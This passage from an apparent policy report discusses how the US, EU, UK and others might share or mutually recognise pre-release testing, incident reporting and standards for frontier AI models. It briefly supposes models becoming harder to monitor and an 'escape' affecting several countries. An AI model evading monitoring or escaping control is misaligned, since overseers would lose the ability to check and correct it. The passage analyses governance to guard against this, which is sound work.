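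Developers already deal with all three systems, so the practical choice is less stark than these arguments suggest. If a model's main danger is hacking, early voluntary access is more useful than a report at launch. A legal duty to record and explain the risk is more useful than a month of hacking tests when the danger is slower or less visible, such as a model becoming harder to monitor.

### Could governments share the work?

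Three governments that test the same model separately will repeat much of the same work, and the developer will wait longer if they test it one after another. Researchers and politicians have proposed several ways to avoid these problems.

The most modest option is to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the EU and Britain, completed its first shared guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would make British and American scores easier to compare, but they don't give anyone access to a model. Two months later, one member asked developers to withhold new models from another member until the first had finished its own tests.

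Governments could also share documents. Christoph suggests that other regulators could build on the information developers prepare for the EU if it proves useful and "portable". Developers could then write one detailed report for several governments. But he worries that the EU might instead produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement and contains little information about safety. Portability also depends on developers measuring the same things in the same way, which they don't yet do.

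Mutual recognition would go further, with each government accepting the others' tests in place of its own. The AI Office might, for example, accept a UK AISI evaluation as the outside evaluation that the Code requires. This looks feasible with Britain, which publishes some of its methods and results. It would be much harder with the NSA, because European officials would have to trust a classified test they couldn't examine. The American test also covers only one of the Code's four risks. Recognition would reduce delay, but it would also remove a second test that might catch what the first team missed. A sensible compromise would be to share routine tests and let each government repeat the few that matter most.

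Incident reports may be the easiest place to start, because the federal government, the states and the EU already want them. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A common form would save time when the same escape affects several countries. But developers might be less frank if they expected their reports to reach a dozen governments, some of which might sue them.

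On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, joined the European Commission in calling for binding rules worldwide, including mandatory testing before release. They also want common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and assessments by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They suggested that a new international body might set standards, check compliance, and bring governments together when models reach agreed levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, the signatories could set conditions for selling those models in their own markets but couldn't inspect them where they were made.

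The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected progress to take time. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws on testing, but it can't negotiate an agreement on the president's behalf, and Trump will be in office until January 2029.
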